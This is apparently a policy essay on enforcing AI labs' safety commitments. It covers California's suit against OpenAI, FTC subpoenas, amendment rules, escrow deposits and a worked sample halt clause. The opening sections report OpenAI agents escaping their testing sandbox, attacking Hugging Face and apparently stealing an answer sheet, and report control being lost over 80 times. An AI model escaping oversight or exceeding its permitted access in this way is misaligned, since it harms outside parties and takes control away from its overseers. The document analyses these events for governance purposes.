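On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law but not SB 53, and the introduction doesn't mention OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds.

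Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to monitor its models robustly, to test them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them, and to run its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. According to Bonta, OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta adds that OpenAI broke its internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

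The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so Bonta can use it against both misleading assurances and the testing itself. It carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which can add up when a company misleads many people. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation under this law and the state's false advertising law.

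The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta argues OpenAI's conduct could endanger the public and critical infrastructure. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. California has used nuisance law against a whole industry's product before. Three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, or taken over companies that had, agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after nearly two decades of litigation.

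SB 53 would have been a poor fit for this case. It penalizes a developer for violating its framework but does not provide for a court order to make testing safer. It also defines most reportable incidents in terms of death, injury or catastrophic damage, so those definitions would not cover a stolen answer sheet.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack, the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behavior. This reasonably answers the claim that OpenAI was unusually reckless. It is a weaker answer to the claim about misleading assurances, because a company that knows everyone struggles to control these models has less excuse for promising constant oversight.

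The suit also shows how hard it is to get evidence. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

### Private groups and the Federal Trade Commission

Four days before Bonta's suit, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their lawyers include Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote the guarded assessment of OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause.

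In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits rely mainly on the danger of AI, citing the companies' own forecasts as evidence, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an association could meet that test by diverting staff time to fight a company's practice, so the nonprofits may be able to sue. Persuading a judge to stop five companies from developing AI will be much harder, since California courts can decline cases that would require them to set complex economic policy.

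Other states are using similar laws. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 for deceptive practices and public nuisance, mostly over ChatGPT's effects on users, and wants to hold Altman personally liable.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

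To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim would mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A false claim about a chatbot's privacy easily qualifies, but few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's threshold for automated research. For a first offense, the FTC also usually gets an order rather than a fine. Violating the order can lead to a large penalty, but the wait can be long by the standards of AI. In 2011, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

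The main routes compare as follows.

| Law | Breach of the company's own framework | Misleading statement | The danger itself | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes, unless honest and reasonable | No | California's Attorney General |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes | Yes | Probably not | New York's Attorney General and the new office |
| EU AI Act | Indirectly, as evidence of a breach of the act | Yes, if the company misinforms the Commission | Yes | The European Commission |
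| California's Unfair Competition Law | Possibly, as an unlawful or unfair practice | Yes | Possibly, as an unfair practice | Public prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property |
| Public nuisance | No | Not by itself | Yes | Mainly public officials |
| FTC Act | Only if the breach made a promise deceptive or was unfair | Yes | Only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot avoid | The FTC |

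### Why a company might promise less

If the law punishes only broken promises, a company's lawyers will advise it to make fewer of them and word them loosely. Suppose one company promises to stop if 20% of novices complete a dangerous task with its model's help, and another promises to take appropriate measures in that case. If 21% of novices succeed, the first company has to stop or face a penalty, while the second can argue that almost anything it does is appropriate.

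Raising the penalty makes this worse. A $1 billion fine would deter a large company from breaking a promise, but it would also give the company a reason to weaken the promise. A $1 million fine would do little of either. A legislature that wants large penalties should therefore also require a minimum level of detail in commitments, as the EU code does with its measurable tiers.

Some evidence supports this worry. According to Nolan, OpenAI defended GPT-5.3-Codex partly by calling its own framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI had published that framework before SB 53 became law, so the law can't have caused the ambiguity, but the ambiguity became more useful to OpenAI once breaking the framework could lead to a penalty. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons, which it had held for some time, and nothing public shows that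 the law influenced the decision.

But vague promises carry legal risks too. Most of the assurances in Bonta's complaint are general claims about monitoring and secure testing, and OpenAI is in court over them. OpenAI may reply that some were puffery, the legal term for claims too vague for anyone to rely on, but a claim of constant oversight is probably specific enough for a court to test. Nuisance law also makes silence less attractive, because a company can be liable for a danger it never promised to control. Companies have also kept making promises despite the lawsuits. Anthropic announced its embedded evaluators and its 14-day wait in the autumn of 2026, although it called the wait an experiment, which would make it hard to enforce.

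Penalties do give companies an incentive to promise less, but it is probably weaker than the pressure from competitors, at least while the penalties are so low. Punishing frankness may do more damage, because another chief executive who saw Amodei's 25% estimate cited in a lawsuit might publish a lower estimate or none at all.

American evidence law deals with a similar problem. Someone who falls on a broken staircase generally can't use the owner's later repair to prove negligence, because owners might otherwise leave stairs broken. A legislature could likewise stop plaintiffs from using a required forecast to prove that a company was careless. They could still use the underlying test results, and could use the forecast to show that the company had lied about it. But the rule could exclude the clearest proof that a company knew about a danger and went ahead anyway.

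### Limits on amendment

A penalty for breaking a promise achieves little if the company can change the promise first. SB 53 allows this as long as the company publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company could loosen a threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. The EU code sets a shorter deadline. Signatories must send the AI Office an updated framework within five business days of confirming it, with a log of what changed and why, but the code doesn't require them to wait before applying the update.

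Companies need some freedom to revise their commitments, because a threshold can turn out to measure the wrong thing, as the Bank of England's 7% unemployment threshold did. A company stuck with such a threshold will either stop for no good reason or ignore it, and ignoring it makes the next threshold less credible.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before the standard first applied to a model (Claude Opus 4). This case is a useful test of the alternatives.

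| Rule | Would the old standard have applied to Opus 4? | Time to fix a threshold that is too strict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free revision | No | None | The company can weaken a promise just before it applies |
| 90-day notice | Yes | 90 days | The company can give notice early, in case it needs to |
| Outside consent | Only if the outsider refused the change | Days to months | The outsider may be too friendly or too stubborn |
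| Revision for later models only | Yes | Until the next model | People can dispute what counts as a new model |
| Money held by a third party | Only if the deposit was worth more to Anthropic than the change | None, if the company pays | The deposit may be too small |

A notice period should apply only when a company loosens its commitment. AI can improve a lot in 90 days, so a company that discovers its threshold is too lax should tighten it immediately. Some changes are hard to classify, such as replacing one test with another. The company could run both tests on its recent models and treat the change as a loosening if any model would require safeguards under the old test but not the new one. Notices should also lapse if the company doesn't use them within a month or so of the notice period ending. Otherwise it could announce a weaker threshold every quarter and always have one ready to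 adopt.

Restricting a revision to later models has a similar effect, and confines a bad threshold to one generation of models. The commitment should define a later model as one whose pretraining starts after the company publishes the change, because a company could otherwise give an existing model extra training and call it new. The rule doesn't suit thresholds that aren't tied to a particular model. Anthropic's July 2026 revision, for example, changed how the company measures the overall pace of AI progress, so a notice period would have worked better there.

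Outside consent can be faster than either if the outsider has a clear test to apply. American courts have one for consent decrees, which are settlements that a judge enforces. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that a party who wants to change such a decree must show a significant change in facts or law, and that the new terms must suit that change. Courts should ordinarily refuse if the party actually anticipated the events it cites.

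Under that test, Anthropic would have had trouble using competition to justify dropping its promise to pause, since its policy had anticipated that rivals might not follow. It could have argued more convincingly that its evaluations could no longer show whether a model had crossed a threshold. But the right fix for that would have been new evaluations or a different burden of proof, a much smaller change than removing the pause.

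The outsider could be the same panel that rules on the threshold, though its members might hesitate to admit that a threshold they had been applying was wrong. A government can also fill this role. Neither California nor OpenAI can end their agreement alone, and Bonta has little reason to give up his rights under it while he is suing the company.

### Money held by a third party

A company can also put money at risk by depositing it with an independent trustee. The trustee would return the money in stages as the company keeps its commitment, and give it away if the company breaks the commitment or loosens it without consent.

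No deposit could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the insurance industry might be unable to either, as Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint points out. But a deposit meant to keep a company to its commitment only has to make breaking it unprofitable. If the company would gain $500 million and sees a 50% chance that the panel would catch the breach, a deposit of just over $1 billion is enough. If that money earns 4% a year in government bonds when the company could have earned 10% elsewhere, the deposit costs the company about $60 million a year.

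The trustee should give a forfeited deposit to a safety research fund that the panel, the company's critics and its competitors don't control, since any of them would profit from a finding against the company if they received the money. The legal form matters too, because courts often refuse to enforce a contract that makes one side pay far more than the other could reasonably have expected to lose. A law requiring the deposit would avoid that problem, and a trust that owns the money from the start might avoid it too.

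A company can change a threshold by forfeiting the deposit, whether or not the threshold was a bad one. If stopping would cost $5 billion, the company will give up a $1 billion deposit to carry on. For a long halt, the deposit can therefore only supplement a legal duty.

Coal mining shows the risk of letting a company guarantee its own obligations. Since 1977, American coal companies have had to post a bond before they dig, and regulators release it in stages as the company restores the land. Some states let large companies "self-bond", or promise to pay from their own finances instead of setting money aside. Three of the biggest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with large self-bonds outstanding. An AI company that pledged its own shares would create a similar problem, because the shares would probably lose much of their value if the company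 had to stop.

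## A sample clause worked through with numbers

The parts of a commitment affect one another, so this section works through a complete clause. In it, an imaginary company promises to halt large training runs if dangerous automation of AI research is likely within six months. A measured proxy triggers the halt automatically, and a panel forecast can trigger it earlier. Figures without a named source are invented.

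### Choosing what to measure and forecast

The obvious proxy is the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic uses in its own threshold for automated research. But analysts can get very different numbers from the same data. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index of AI ability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, and other ways of analyzing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so whether a threshold of 2 had been met would depend on the analysis used.

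People can also disagree about what has to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, and worked out what that implied for its researchers. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, labor has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. So a clause that specifies only "doubling the speed of research" could take effect long before overall progress doubles.

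A fixed set of tests would be clearer, but the tests become too easy as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. A company that would lose billions from a halt can afford that, but someone would have to keep writing harder tasks.

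The sample clause instead uses the share of the company's research tasks that AI leads. Anthropic's index of its own research has levels from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 4, according to IT之家, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor the index. Under the sample clause, an outside evaluator with staff at the company draws 400 tasks at random from the company's records each quarter and counts those at level 4 or above.

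The panel also needs a precise event to forecast. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) distinguishes AI fully automating AI research from the accelerating progress that might follow and produce superintelligence. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident that the first would come soon, but only moderately more confident about the second. A panel asked about "dangerous automation" could forecast either. The clause uses something close to the first, because an auditor can observe it and it should come earlier. The drawback is that AI could lead nearly all the research without progress accelerating to superintelligence.

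### The clause

| Part | Text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI leads at least 90% of the company's AI research tasks. | An auditor can count tasks. |
| Measured trigger | AI leads at least 50% of the tasks in the quarterly sample. The sample's figure counts, whatever its margin of error. | Half could become nearly all within six months. |
| Forecast trigger | The panel puts the chance of the event within six months, if the company does not halt, at 30% or more. | At 30%, a halt is worth its cost. |
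| Combining rule | The median of five sealed forecasts counts. The evaluator draws the panelists by lot from an agreed list of people with no stake in the result. | A median limits the effect of extreme forecasts. |
| Deadline | The evaluator publishes the share within 30 days of the quarter's end, and the panel publishes its forecasts within 45. | The panel sees the latest share before it forecasts. |
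| Default | A missing share or forecast counts as 100% until it arrives. | The company gains nothing from delay. |
| Required action | Within seven days, the company stops all training runs above 10²⁵ operations, including reinforcement learning, and halves its computing power for capabilities research. | Stopping pretraining alone does little. |
| Exception clause | If a competitor releases a model that the evaluator rates above the company's best, the company may train models up to that level. The limit on research computing stays. | Outsiders can examine a released model. |
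| Release condition | The halt ends if the share is below 50% and the median forecast below 20%, or if four panelists vote that the company's safeguards are adequate. The panel votes every quarter. | The gap between 20% and 30% prevents repeated stopping and starting. |
| Amendment rule | Stricter terms apply immediately. Unless four panelists agree otherwise, looser terms apply after 90 days and never to a halt in force. The same rule covers changes to this rule. | The company cannot escape a finding it sees coming. |

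The 50% threshold allows for rapid growth. If a company at 50% gained 25 points in six months, about as many as Anthropic gained in 2026, it would reach 75%. But a new technology often spreads slowly at first and then quickly, with its odds (the share divided by the remainder) growing at a steady rate. Anthropic's rise from about 1% to 26% multiplied its odds by about 35, and the same growth in odds would take a company from 50% to 97%. The clause's 90% falls between these results, and two data points aren't enough to tell which pattern is right.

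The 30% comes from the threshold formula. Suppose a halt costs $6 billion a quarter, the event would bring a 10% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and halting would avert a fifth of that expected loss. If the event were certain, a halt would save 0.1 × 0.2 × $1,000 billion, or $20 billion, on average. A halt therefore breaks even when the chance of the event is 6/20, or 30%. Most people would take "likely" to mean more than 50%, so the clause uses 30% instead of that word.

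The calculation also shows why the required action has to cover research. Lifland estimates that a six-week halt to pretraining alone gains only days. If the halt averted 2% of the loss instead of 20%, it would save at most $2 billion and cost $6 billion, so no forecast could justify it.

Either trigger could fail if used alone, because a measured share may rise too late and a panel's estimate may be too low. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR's estimate was about 2.

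The exception for competitors could undo much of the halt within months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But without such an exception, a company would probably refuse to sign or abandon the clause later. Under this clause, the company at least can't invoke the exception by guessing at a rival's secret progress.

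The clause has no penalty for a breach. Even if the evaluator were certain to notice one, a forfeited deposit would have to exceed $6 billion to deter the company from ignoring the halt for one quarter. Few companies would agree to that, so the clause would need to be backed by a law.

### Four quarters

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-led tasks in the sample | 72 of 400 | 116 of 400 | 168 of 400 | 212 of 400 |
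| AI-led share | 18% | 29% | 42% | 53% |
| Panel forecasts (%) | 2, 4, 5, 10, 25 | 8, 15, 24, 45, 70 | 18, 31, 38, 55, 80 | 15, 25, 33, 50, 75 |
| Median | 5% | 24% | 38% | 33% |
| Expected saving from a halt (median × $20 billion) | $1 billion | $4.8 billion | $7.6 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Decision | Continue | Continue | Halt | Keep halting |

Neither trigger is close to being met in the first quarter. In the second quarter, the outcome depends on the rule for combining forecasts. Using their mean, 32.4%, would have started a halt.

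In the third quarter the share is still below 50%, but the panel's median passes 30%, so the company has to stop three months before the measured trigger would have required it to.

The share keeps rising during the halt because staff hand more work to the models they already have. With 400 tasks, the margin of error on the fourth quarter's 53% is about 5 percentage points, so the true share could be 48%. The company can't use this to dispute the finding, because the clause uses the sample's figure. The panel votes 3 to 2 that the company's safeguards are adequate, one vote short of the four required, and the halt continues, costing another $6 billion.

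### Five tests

Suppose first that the company delays the audit. The default treats the missing share as 100%, so the company has to halt as if it had failed. It has seven days to stop its training runs, so a three-day delay, like the one Anthropic disclosed in 2024, would cost nothing. A 30-day delay would halt training for 23 days and cost $1.5 billion, at about $67 million a day. The main drawback of this default is that the company would pay the same if the evaluator caused the delay. The default also doesn't help if the company supplies its records on time but leaves some out, so the evaluator needs enough access to notice what is missing.

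Using the median limits the effect of an extreme forecast. If the panelist who reported 70% in the second quarter had reported 99%, the median would have stayed at 24%. But if the panelist who reported 8% had reported 99%, the median would have risen to 45% and started a halt. A report of 31% from the same person would also have started a halt, and would have looked much more reasonable. In the third quarter, no single panelist could have prevented the halt, because the median would have stayed at 31% or higher. The median therefore protects the company from exaggeration by a panelist whose forecast is already high, but one panelist can still start a halt by raising a low forecast when the panel is closely divided.

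The default counts any forecast that misses the deadline as 100%. In the first quarter, any two panelists could have been absent without triggering a halt. In the second, the absence of any one of the three least worried panelists would have raised the median to 45%. The company would then pay $67 million a day, after the first week, because a panelist was late. This gives it a reason to send the panel its documents promptly. A panelist who wants a halt gains no extra power by staying silent, since reporting 100% has the same effect. Reserve panelists would reduce the number of forecasts missed because of illness or resignation.

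Suppose that, a week before the third quarter's forecasts, the company announces that it is raising the forecast threshold from 30% to 40%. The panel's 38% would fall short of the new threshold, but under the amendment rule the old one still applies, so the company has to halt. The new threshold takes effect 83 days after the finding, just before the fourth quarter's forecasts. Without the words "never to a halt in force", the company could then argue that a 33% forecast no longer justified the halt.

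Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. It revised its research threshold on July 8, 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold among the changes since the previous report. Under the sample rule, the new wording could not have taken effect until October 6 unless four panelists had agreed to it sooner. The drawback is that a company may have to follow a mistaken threshold for months if it can't persuade four panelists.

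The clause works least well after a false alarm. Suppose that six months after the third quarter's forecast, AI leads 64% of the company's research, far short of the 90% threshold. The company has spent $12 billion on the halt and wants to resume. But the panel gave the event only a 38% chance, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast would look wrong 62% of the time. The halt may also have prevented the event.

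The share really is above 50% and will probably stay there, even if everyone now agrees that this level is harmless, so the next audit probably won't reverse the result as it would if the sample had been unlucky. The company can resume fully only if four panelists accept its safeguards, and nobody has a reliable method for proving that such safeguards work. Two cautious panelists could therefore prolong the halt indefinitely, at a cost of $6 billion a quarter, unless a competitor's release activates the exception. A drafter could let three votes end the halt once the median forecast has stayed below 20% for two quarters. That would limit the cost of a false alarm, but one panelist's mistake could then end a halt that was still needed.

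### A checklist for existing commitments

These questions apply to any commitment with a disputed trigger. The questions about missed deadlines and amendments matter most, because a bad answer to either can let a company escape the commitment without disputing a forecast.

1. Would two people who disagree about AI risk agree on what would meet the trigger?
2. Which number counts, and how do the drafters combine several estimates into one?
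3. Who makes the finding, and what would they lose by admitting that the trigger is met?
4. What happens if the test or the finding is late?
5. What must the company stop or add, by what date, and would doing so reduce the danger much?
6. Can the company use an exception on the strength of its own evidence?
7. What would end the promised action, and could that realistically happen?
8. How soon can the company apply a weaker version, and can anyone refuse it?
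9. Would ignoring the commitment cost the company more than keeping it?
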